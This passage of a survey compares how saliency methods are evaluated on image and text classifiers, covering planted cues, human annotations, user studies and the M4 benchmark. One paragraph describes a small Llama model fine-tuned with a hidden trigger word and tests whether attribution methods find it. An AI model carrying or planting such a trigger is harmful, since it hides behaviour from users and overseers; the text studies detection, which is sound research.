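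| Data | Explanation | Cue's share of the input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | Five saliency methods | 40% of the area on average | 69% of the score for the best method, SHAP |
| Beer reviews | Attention weights | 7.9% of the words | 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs |
| Beer reviews | Extracted rationales | 7.9% of the words | Nearly the best possible selection, with one exception |

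A random map would score the cue's share of the input. Measured from that baseline, SHAP covered about half the distance to a perfect score, and attention about 3 per cent. This gap is only weak evidence of a difference between images and text, because the study tested no explanation method on both. The recurrent network may partly explain attention's weak result, since it mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours before the attention weights apply. A high weight on "beer" can then pass on information about the "the" before it.

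The rationales had an advantage over every saliency method because their classifier sees only the selected words, so training forces the selection to include articles. In a harder version of the task, Zhou and colleagues made the articles in one half of each review follow the label and chose those in the other half at random. The rationales consisted almost entirely of articles, but the version trained by reinforcement learning missed some informative ones and included uninformative ones. When the informative articles were in the second half, attention gave them 12.0 per cent of its weight on average and the uninformative ones 12.6 per cent.

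### A protocol for planted words

Bastings and colleagues supply what this comparison lacks, a test of ordinary saliency methods on text. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1", and used them to build three cues for a two-class task:

- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
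- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the label is 0 if "#0" comes first and 1 if "#1" does.

To make a synthetic example, they draw a text from the original dataset, insert the cue at random positions and set the label according to the cue, regardless of the text's content. These examples make the training set 20 per cent larger. For the two-token cues, they also insert just one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that the model can't predict the label from that token alone.

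They then train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and test both on texts that all contain the cue. The model trained on mixed data was right 99.7 to 100 per cent of the time, which shows that it learned the rule. The other model was right 50 per cent of the time, which shows that nothing else in those texts predicts the label. On the original test sets, learning the cue lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

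Two measures compare each saliency map with the planted tokens. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scored tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the cue's size (one or two tokens). Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find the whole cue. If a map of "The movie #1 is great #0" ranks "#1" first, "great" second and "#0" third, its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 3.

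### Results for LSTM and BERT

Bastings and colleagues used SST-2, the longer IMDB film reviews, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives precision as a range over the three datasets. The special-token baseline is the unknown token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT. LIME used 3,000 altered copies with the unknown token as filler.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
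|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
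| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The L2 norm of the gradient was nearly perfect on BERT but mediocre on the LSTM. Input times gradient was good on the LSTM but poor on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make the gradient less noisy.

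BERT's architecture also suggests why the mean and input times gradient do so badly there. Before its first layer, BERT normalises each token's vector by subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their spread. Adding the same small amount to every entry therefore doesn't affect later computations, so the entries of the gradient must sum to zero, and their mean is just rounding error. The normalisation also largely undoes proportional changes to the vector, which are what input times gradient measures. The LSTM has no such step. If this explanation is right, the failure has little to do with text and would recur in any model that normalises its input vectors this way.

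A method that found a single token did not always find two. On IMDB with the LSTM, input times gradient had a precision of 1.00 for the single token and 0.35 for the token in context. Its mean rank for the token in context was 212, worse than the 161 of a random order, so the method often put one token near the top and the other near the bottom. A negative score for one of the tokens would produce this pattern.

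Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For the single-token cue in Wikipedia comments, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000, and using 3,000 made little further difference. Using the mask token instead of the unknown token lowered LIME's precision from 0.88 to 0.62 for the token-in-context cue in SST-2, perhaps because fine-tuning never uses the mask token. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 barely improved integrated gradients. Another group, which averaged over embedding dimensions, found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to a poor configuration.

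### Place, absence and order

When the cue is a region of an image, a researcher can measure how much of the saliency score falls inside it. A larger region captures more of the score by chance, and in the bird photographs a random map would have scored 40 per cent. When the cue is a single planted word, the words are ranked by score and precision at k measures only whether the planted word comes first. In a review of 20 tokens, a random ranking would put it first 5 per cent of the time.

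A saliency method can highlight the place where a cue would appear even when the cue is absent. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 2026 textbook, a classifier learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". On images with the square, the highest score fell on that corner 96 per cent of the time for the gradient and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. On images without it, the figures were 56 and 92 per cent. The textbook takes the last figure as a sign that Grad-CAM reveals the shortcut even when the square is missing. Zhou and colleagues were less encouraged, because the saliency methods they tested often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

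A saliency method can't highlight a missing word, because there is no token for it. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, partly avoided this problem by scoring features inside GPT-2, a small language model, instead of words. They compared pairs of sentences that differed by one insertion or deletion. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.792 for inserted sentiment and 0.520 for deleted sentiment.

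Order is even harder for a saliency map to show. In the ordered-pair task, "#0 … #1" and "#1 … #0" have opposite labels, but the best possible map ranks the same two tokens highest for both. Its precision is 1.00, and it shows that both tokens matter, but not that their order decides the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that saliency scores don't show how parts of the input interact. Images can pose the same problem, for example if the label depends on which of two shapes is on the left, but the cues planted in the image studies described here work by being present or absent.

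### Networks with known mechanisms

Even when a planted cue is well verified, the network's internal computation remains unknown. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore set the weights of small networks by hand, so that each applies one simple rule to a table of numbers. They compare this to unit tests in software, which check one behaviour at a time.

In one rule, a switch c cancels the contribution of a number x. If x would add 5 to the output and the switch is on, the output is 0. The benchmark counts +5 for x and −5 for c as correct. Gradient methods receive a large error because the cancellation makes the gradient zero, so they give both inputs a score of zero. But the expected scores depend on the order in which the inputs are removed. Lee and colleagues turn off the switch first, which raises the output to 5, and then remove x, which lowers it to 0. If x is removed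 first, the output never changes and both scores are zero. So complete knowledge of a network determines which inputs can affect the output, but it doesn't always determine their scores.

Another test relies only on knowing that some inputs have no effect on the predicted probabilities and should receive no score. This was enough to expose a software error in Captum, a popular software library. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a baseline input through the network, had an average error of 62.9 because the library applied a normalisation step to the wrong output. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

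*XAI-Units* uses trained networks for images and text. The image task is to recognise shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds that reveal nothing about the class. With a convolutional network, the three methods tested put 94 to 96 per cent of the absolute score on the object or its outline, but only 68 to 71 per cent with a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer is less tied to local regions because it can attend to any patch. The methods' results may therefore be accurate for the transformer, since a network need not ignore an uninformative background.

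In the text experiment, two versions of a small Llama model were fine-tuned to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle", and both responded to the word every time. The more aggressively trained version's accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 50 to 8 per cent. On that version, deleting one token at a time gave the trigger a score of 1.00, compared with 0.37 for LIME and 0.04 for integrated gradients. On the milder version, no method gave it a score above 0.08. Evidently, a model can respond reliably to a trigger without the trigger dominating the scores.

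Integrated gradients is the only method that *XAI-Units* applied to both images and text. It scored 0.95 on the convolutional network, 0.68 on the vision transformer and 0.04 on the language model. Lee and colleagues attribute the language model's low score to the straight path between embeddings, which passes through points that match no token. However, the image and text scores are not on the same scale. The image score uses absolute values throughout, while the text score uses the trigger's signed total and counts only positive scores in the denominator, so it can be negative. The models also differ greatly in size and task.

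### From planted cues to natural ones

Success on planted cues may not predict success on natural ones. Unlike an invented token or a watermark, which is conspicuous and perfectly predictive, a natural shortcut may be faint and unreliable, and the researcher may not suspect it exists.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Saliency maps could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who knew what to look for and had images that contained them. All the methods struggled to reveal the blur. Without images that contained the cue, the maps did not clearly show that the network relied on it.

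The maps also gave false positives. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. For the plain gradient on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. Large blank areas may inflate both values, but the comparison shows why a planted-cue test needs a control model that ignores the cue. Bastings and colleagues report precision only for models that had learned the cue, so a method that favours unfamiliar tokens in general could have scored higher for that reason alone.

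*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* planted a watermark in a set of horse and zebra photographs at increasing rates. At a rate of 25 per cent, the watermark already ranked about 2.3 on average among 12 image segments, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. The study presents this as early detection of a shortcut, but the watermark could also score highly because it stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) can separate these possibilities because it trains networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs, with a watermark in 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, in half of each, or in none. It concludes that explanations follow how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

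Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, made the planted cue more like natural text by using actors' names in film reviews. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. Although the names were in just 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, putting the misleading name into a test review lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 33 points on average. They then tested whether a saliency method scores the planted name higher than a random name in the same review, which guards against methods that highlight every name. LIME and their own method both separated the two names better than integrated gradients did. Their method traces label information in individual attention heads back to the tokens and needs one run of the model, compared with LIME's 3,000. It was also better than the other two at finding a natural shortcut, the rating "4/10",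 in reviews without planted names.

Yang and Kim answer the objection that a planted cue is an easy test by arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This argument supports rejecting methods that fail, but not trusting those that pass. It also assumes that the researcher knows which test is easier. But when input times gradient was tested with BERT on SST-2, its precision was 0.29 for the single token and 0.58 for the token in context, which was supposedly harder. The token in context has a higher chance level, but not by enough to explain the difference.

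Lee and colleagues defend their hand-built networks by arguing that only such models are guaranteed to fit their data and behave as expected. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train a similar one that is certain to use a known cue and try the chosen saliency method on it. For checking whether a model relies on a suspected keyword, the results of Bastings and colleagues support using the L2 norm of the gradient with BERT, and input times gradient, integrated gradients or LIME with an LSTM trained on the same data.

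## Comparing saliency maps with human judgement

Planted cues give a known correct answer only for specially trained models, so researchers often test saliency maps from ordinary models by comparing them with human annotations. Vision researchers check whether a map highlights the object, and language researchers check whether it highlights the words that people gave as their reason for a label. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that proposed tests of explanations. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with annotated or synthetic datasets, which include planted cues as well as human annotations.

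### Pointing at the object

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game. The game takes the highest-scored pixel in the map for a class and counts a hit if that pixel lies on an annotated object of the class. The accuracy for each class is hits / (hits + misses), and the final score is the average over classes. Zhang and colleagues used boxes around the objects in the PASCAL VOC dataset and exact outlines, called segmentation masks, in the COCO dataset. They also counted a hit if the pixel was up to 15 pixels outside the object, because some maps were only seven cells across.

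Overlap scores use more of the map. The researcher keeps the pixels above some threshold and calculates the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the kept region and the annotation divided by the total area they cover together. In a stricter version, the researcher draws a box around the kept region and counts the map as correct if this box and the annotated box have an IoU above 0.5.

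Suppose a photograph is divided into a 10 by 10 grid, and the box around a cat covers 4 by 4 cells. The highest-scored cell is on the cat's ear, which counts as a hit in the pointing game. Twelve cells score above the threshold, and eight of them lie inside the box. The intersection over union (IoU) is 8 / (16 + 12 − 8) = 0.4, so the same map fails the overlap test.

The two scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues' excitation backprop has a contrastive version that, for example, subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". With GoogleNet, the contrastive version hit the object in 85.1 per cent of cases on PASCAL VOC, compared with 79.3 per cent for the plain version. In a box test on ImageNet, however, the contrastive version was wrong 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 38.7 per cent for the plain version. Contrastive maps mark the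 most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but not for finding the box around the whole object.

Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent on PASCAL VOC, slightly more than relevance propagation scored on one of the networks (68.1 per cent). Pointing at the centre scored only 42.6 per cent on the VOC images with a small target and at least one other kind of object, and 27.7 per cent on COCO. A method's pointing score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for pointing at the centre of the same images.

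Results also depend on how ties are handled. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels may share the maximum. Quantus, a popular software library, counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. When *Playing the network backward* instead drew one of the tied pixels at random, LIME and KernelSHAP lost most of their advantage.

### Matching the words that people marked

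For text, the annotation is a human rationale, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. DeYoung and colleagues' *ERASER* benchmark has three scores for plausibility, meaning agreement with human rationales. Two of them apply to a discrete selection of words and use the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the selection that matches the rationale and recall R is the share of the rationale that the selection covers.

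- Token F1 compares individual tokens.
- IOU F1 compares whole spans of text and counts a selected span as correct if its IoU with a marked span is above 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues borrowed this measure from computer vision.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, uses the full ranking. It calculates precision and recall at every possible cut-off.

The text "The movie is great. I really liked it." has ten tokens, including the full stops. Suppose annotators marked "great" and "I really liked it", and a saliency map's top three tokens are "great", "liked" and "movie". Two of these three tokens are among the five marked ones, so token F1 is 0.50. For IOU F1, "great" matches exactly, but "liked" covers only a quarter of its span, so it does not count as a match. One of three selected spans and one of two marked spans match, which gives 0.40. If the ranking continues with "really",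 "it" and "I", the average precision at the five marked tokens, a common estimate of AUPRC, is 0.88.

In a long text, a random ranking has an AUPRC close to the share of marked tokens, so chance levels vary as widely as in the pointing game. Random scores had an AUPRC of 0.594 on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and 0.014 on the medical trial reports.

DeYoung and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's output falls when the top tokens are removed. Each cell gives AUPRC first and comprehensiveness second.

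| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.385 / 0.142 | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.259 / 0.058 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 / 0.080 | 0.585 / 0.124 | 0.544 / 0.223 | 0.594 / 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 / 0.105 | 0.416 / 0.180 | 0.513 / 0.437 | 0.357 / 0.081 |

On the film reviews, the three methods rank in opposite orders on agreement with people and on comprehensiveness. On CoS-E, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did, even though its top words had about three times as much effect on the model as those picked by random scores. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with rationales, LIME was best on both measures, so the two measures don't always conflict.

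DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention tends to be plausible but less faithful. But the largest gaps in favour of attention may be an artefact. On the medical reports, attention had an AUPRC of 0.506 and a comprehensiveness of −0.002. If a map gives every token the same score, its precision-recall curve has only two points. The area under a straight line between them, from a precision of 1 down to the share of marked tokens (0.014), is about (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507. Nearly uniform attention could therefore produce the reported value without matching the human annotations. BoolQ, where attention scored 0.525, shows a similar pattern.

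### What a box and a rationale record

A bounding box shows where an object is, and an annotator can draw one without thinking about how anyone would recognise the object. A rationale is closer to an explanation because it marks the words a person gave as the reason for a label. However, it explains that person's decision, and neither kind of annotation contains information about the model.

If a husky classifier relies on snow, a faithful map scores the snow highest, so it misses in the pointing game and its IoU with the dog may be zero. The newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", but annotators would mark words about religion, so the top-ranked words in a faithful map would have a precision of zero. An unfaithful map that marks the dog or the religious words does well on these tests. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) therefore treats boxes and masks only as a proxy, and also reports deletion, insertion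 and weight randomisation.

A saliency map can highlight something other than the named object even when the classifier is well trained. In one of the failures that Zhang and colleagues show, the map for "sink" points to the tap, because the two usually occur together. Their map for "father" concentrates on the child, which is sensible evidence because a man is harder to identify as a father without a child nearby.

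How people annotate also affects the scores. A bounding box includes background in its corners, and the rationales in most *ERASER* datasets are whole sentences, including words such as "the". A map that marks only the decisive words therefore has low recall. For e-SNLI, annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the answer was neither, the instructions allowed them to highlight words only in the second sentence. But a model has to compare both sentences, so a faithful map could score lower for marking words in the first.

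Annotators also disagree with each other. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. κ ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.85 on FEVER, a set of factual claims. They collected additional rationales for some datasets because annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence for the label. If an annotator marks "great" and stops, a map that ranks "liked" first seems wrong even though "liked" is equally good evidence.

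Some vision studies now collect annotations that resemble rationales. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of seven artworks that they considered relevant to a class, such as "Virgin Mary", and then ranked seven saliency maps by how well they matched. Marking regions gives people more freedom than drawing a box, but the comparison still measures whether the map agrees with the viewer.

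### Do heatmaps help people judge an image classifier?

A more practical test measures whether people make better decisions with a map than without one. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a study of 320 lay participants, about half of whom saw ImageNet photographs and half Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds. For each of 30 images, participants saw the label chosen by a ResNet-34 and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. The network classified a third of the images in the study correctly and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third contained faint noise designed to fool it.

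Each participant had one kind of extra help, or none. One group saw maps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Extremal perturbation, a saliency method, searches for a small set of pixels that maximises the class score. The table gives participants' average accuracy in per cent.

| Additional help | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
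| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM raised participants' accuracy by 0.14 points, while the standard deviation across participants was about 8 points. The three kinds of map did not differ significantly. On Stanford Dogs, extremal perturbation significantly lowered accuracy, by 5 points. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often mark a large part of the dog's body without singling out a feature that identifies the breed.

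The results were better for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Participants' accuracy, weighted by how often the network gets such images right or wrong, was 84.79 per cent without a map and up to 88.77 per cent with one. But all three kinds of map helped, including the one made without the classifier, so the gain can't come entirely from information about what the classifier used.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores predict which maps help people. For 150 correctly classified images from each dataset, they correlated each map's score with participants' accuracy on that image. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the box test. With extremal perturbation on ImageNet, and with either method on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Some image-map pairs were seen by as few as two participants, so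 accuracy per image was noisy, which lowers any correlation. The true relationship may be stronger, but these data don't support using a pointing score to predict usefulness.

In a smaller test with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.00 per cent of the time, while the six who saw similar training images were right 76.67 per cent of the time. Expertise did not appear to make Grad-CAM more useful.

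### Can readers predict a text classifier?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured understanding more directly by asking people to predict a model's output. They tested 32 students, who gave 2,166 responses, on a film-review classifier and on a model that predicts income from a table of personal data. They used two tasks:

- In forward simulation, students study 16 examples with the model's outputs and predict its outputs on new inputs. They then study the same examples with explanations and predict again.
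- In counterfactual simulation, students see an input and the model's output, and predict the output for an edited version of the input. They do this first without explanations and then with them.

The forward test uses separate inputs for study and prediction, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted output and would reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal also balanced the examples so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

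On film reviews, students were right about 63 per cent of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 0.99 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −9 to +11, p = 0.834). On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points (p = 0.014). None of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped on text, but the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a useful effect.

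One example shows why a list of word scores may not be enough to predict how an edit will affect a classifier's output. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the prediction negative. LIME's explanation included all three original words, but their weights were below 0.04, compared with a constant term of 0.91. There was no sign in those weights that the edits would reverse the prediction, and across all the methods only 7 of 13 responses were right.

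Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, although its effect on accuracy was negligible. A one-point increase in rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings were more useful.

*Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 thesis, describes similar prediction tests on images. Participants studied five photographs of huskies or wolves with a biased classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new ones. Uninformative explanations made people worse at this than no explanation. Replacing participants with language models would make such tests cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation.

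The main image and text studies measured different abilities. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants judged whether a label was correct, while in Hase and Bansal's, students predicted what the model would do. Someone could do well at the first task by recognising the object and ignoring the map, so the weak results in both studies don't show that saliency maps are equally useful for images and text.

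### Reading a heatmap and reading highlighted words

Even a faithful map can mislead if people misread it. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how people read such maps. The words of 150 short reviews were given random scores, with stronger scores coloured a deeper red. Fifty crowdworkers then rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each review was to the model. Because the scores were random, any effect of the words themselves on the 7,500 ratings had to come from the readers.

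Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people mostly read the maps as intended. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, words in longer sentences got lower ones, and ratings rose over the course of the experiment. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3, despite noting that it was red.

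Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments, and sentence length affected them in the first two. Sentiment affected them only in the first, though the German experiment did not test sentiment. In German, capital letters also raised the ratings. On the continuous scale underlying the seven answers, the estimated effect was 1.91 (standard error 0.96) for words in full capitals and 0.41 (0.12) for words with an initial capital.

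Replacing the colours with a bar above each word removed the effect of word length, because every bar has the same width. It also lowered the ratings overall by 0.60 on the same scale. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the predicted biases removed the drift over time but distorted the ratings by word length in a new way.

A large object in an image can receive a large red area on a heatmap, much as a long word does in text. *See What I Mean?* (2025) proposes that viewers attend first to the most prominent red region and then interpret it using their knowledge of the subject and the model. Schuff and colleagues gave words random scores to separate the effect of the map from that of the text, but none of the image studies described here did the same with pixels. The effects of word length, sentence length and sentiment have therefore been shown only for text, although the sentiment effect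 may have a counterpart in images, such as a tendency to overrate faces.

Eye-tracking studies found that people looking at natural scenes prefer the centre, which led Schuff and colleagues to test whether a word's position matters. They found an effect in German but not in either English experiment.

People can agree too readily with a model on both images and text. Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made people more likely to accept the classifier's label. On dog photographs altered to fool the network, this often meant accepting a wrong label. They cite earlier work on text by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations raised acceptance whether or not the model was right. People may therefore be more accurate with a map because they defer to a model that is usually correct.

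Many recent studies still rely mainly on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether image maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), five medical experts each classified 200 articles and rated how helpful the highlighted words were. These designs measure satisfaction, and the participants could not check whether a map was faithful.

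Other studies give participants a task, but the task is often to identify an object. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants see a heatmap and the part of the image it selects, then name the object. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps for images with at least two objects and chose which object the model was focusing on. These tasks test whether a map is easy to read. But if the model recognised a boat by the water, a faithful map would highlight the water and lead participants to an answer that the study counts as wrong.

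In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of a system for detecting fake reviews, the vast majority of participants judged highlighted words negatively, though a few liked them for quick reading. One participant thought an explanation showed "whether the review is good", confusing the quality of the review with the system's reasons.

### Is plausibility worth measuring?

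Agreement with annotations is easy to measure and doesn't require altered inputs, so distribution shift can't affect it. It can also expose faults in a method. If an image contains a cat and a dog, and a method gives nearly the same map for both classes, it will miss at least one of them in the pointing game unless the animals overlap. If the classifier is known to distinguish the classes by the animals themselves, the miss is evidence against the method. This argument is weaker for images with a single central object, because an edge detector may also do well on them.

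Plausible explanations also have uses that don't depend on faithfulness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) grants that a written reason can communicate a possibility, assist annotators or suggest a hypothesis, even if it doesn't identify what caused a decision. A highlighted sentence in a medical article can likewise save a reader time whether or not the classifier relied on it.

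Plausibility is a misleading measure of whether a map explains the model when the model relies on something people would not expect. This flaw is more serious than noise, because these are the cases where developers most need a saliency map. A developer who chose the method whose maps agree best with human judgement could be choosing the one that best hides shortcuts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* makes a similar point, that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can conceal spurious correlations.

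Human rationales may not accurately describe how people made their decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* cites psychological experiments in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. The words an annotator marks may therefore be a justification made up afterwards.

When a saliency map looks wrong, the method or the model may be at fault, and Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a viewer can't tell which. Evidence from another test that the method is faithful would help to separate the two. If deletion tests and planted cues support a method on a given classifier, a low pointing score is a reason to suspect that the classifier uses the background. The developer can check by changing the background and seeing whether the prediction changes.

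## Running the same metrics on image and text models

Many of the contrasts between images and text described so far come from studies that also differed in models, settings and measures. Li and colleagues built the M4 benchmark to apply one set of metrics to both image and text models. For images, it uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs (five from each class), five convolutional networks (VGG16, MobileNet-V3 and three sizes of ResNet) and four vision transformers. For text, it uses film reviews and five transformers fine-tuned to classify their sentiment (DistilBERT, two sizes of BERT, ERNIE 2.0 and RoBERTa).

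### Two metrics without deletion

Three of the five metrics are the average fall in the model's output when the most relevant parts of the input are removed first, the area between the output curves for most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first removal, and infidelity. The other two don't remove anything from the input.

The consensus score measures how closely the map for one model matches the average map over many models. If A(x, g) is the map that a method produces for input x and model g, and there are n models, the score for model f is

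cos( (1/n) Σ_g A(x, g), A(x, f) )

Li and colleagues use the average map as a substitute for the missing correct map when there are many well-trained models. But a faithful method should produce different maps for models that rely on different evidence. An edge detector, which ignores the model, would get a perfect score of 1. A high consensus score is therefore informative only for methods that pass a randomisation test.

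The number of models also affects the score, because each model's own map is part of the average. For n unrelated maps of equal norm, the score is 1/√n, which is 0.33 for nine models and 0.50 for four.

The patch score comes from a planted-cue test. Li and colleagues paint patches onto randomly chosen training images, reverse the labels of those images and train a network on the result. They then measure how well the saliency scores separate the patch from the rest of the image. In their view, only the patch can lead to a correct prediction, but this holds only if the new label doesn't depend on the original class. Otherwise, the network would also need the object. On ResNet-50, the patch score was 1.000 for Grad-CAM, 0.999 for integrated gradients and 0.998 for SmoothGrad, so the test hardly separates the three methods, though all scored far above the 0.078 for random scores.

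### What the benchmark found

Correlations between the metrics ranged from −0.59 to 0.58. Infidelity is the only metric for which lower is better, so its correlation of −0.59 with the consensus score indicates agreement. Infidelity, the consensus score and the area between the curves broadly agreed. The average fall when the most relevant parts were removed first was almost unrelated to the consensus score (−0.01) and to infidelity (−0.06). Its correlation with the area between the curves was only 0.29, even though that area is partly computed from it.

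These correlations probably describe image models only. The reported p-values fit a sample of about 35, the number of combinations of image model and saliency method. Including the text models would add another 30. The correlations also mix differences between methods with differences between models. For example, a fragile network will show a large fall in output whichever method is used.

To rank the methods, Li and colleagues standardise each metric within each model, as z = (score − mean) / standard deviation, reverse the sign for infidelity and add up the results. Standardising gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM came first with a total of 1.2, and its lead of 0.002 in the patch test contributed about 1.2 of that. Without the patch test, SmoothGrad would have come first with roughly 0.5, followed by Grad-CAM with roughly 0.0 and integrated gradients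 with roughly −0.5.

The table shows the totals for the transformers. BT/H and BT/T are two versions of one method designed for transformers, and GA (generic attribution) is also a method for transformers.

| Model | BT/H | BT/T | GA | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT small | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.7 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| ViT base | 2.6 | 1.9 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| ViT large | 1.7 | 2.0 | −4.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
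| ViT MAE | 4.9 | 4.8 | −5.7 | −3.1 | −1.0 |
| DistilBERT | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −5.1 |
| BERT base | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −5.6 |
| BERT large | −0.9 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4.1 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −3.7 |
| RoBERTa | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.9 | −2.5 |

SmoothGrad came last on every text model. Li and colleagues suspect that the amount of noise to add to the embeddings is hard to tune.

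No method ranked first on every model. The two versions of BT led on all four vision transformers but fell below average on BERT large. Integrated gradients came first on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 but not on ResNet-50. LIME, included only in the text comparison, came first on BERT large and ERNIE. Li and colleagues describe its scores as consistently high, yet it came fifth of six on BERT base and RoBERTa. They also note that LIME's procedure overlaps with the deletion tests used to evaluate it.

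On each model, the methods' totals add up to zero, so a total shows only how a method compares with the others on that model. SmoothGrad's totals of −5.6 on BERT base and −0.8 on ViT base therefore don't show that it is less faithful on text than on images.

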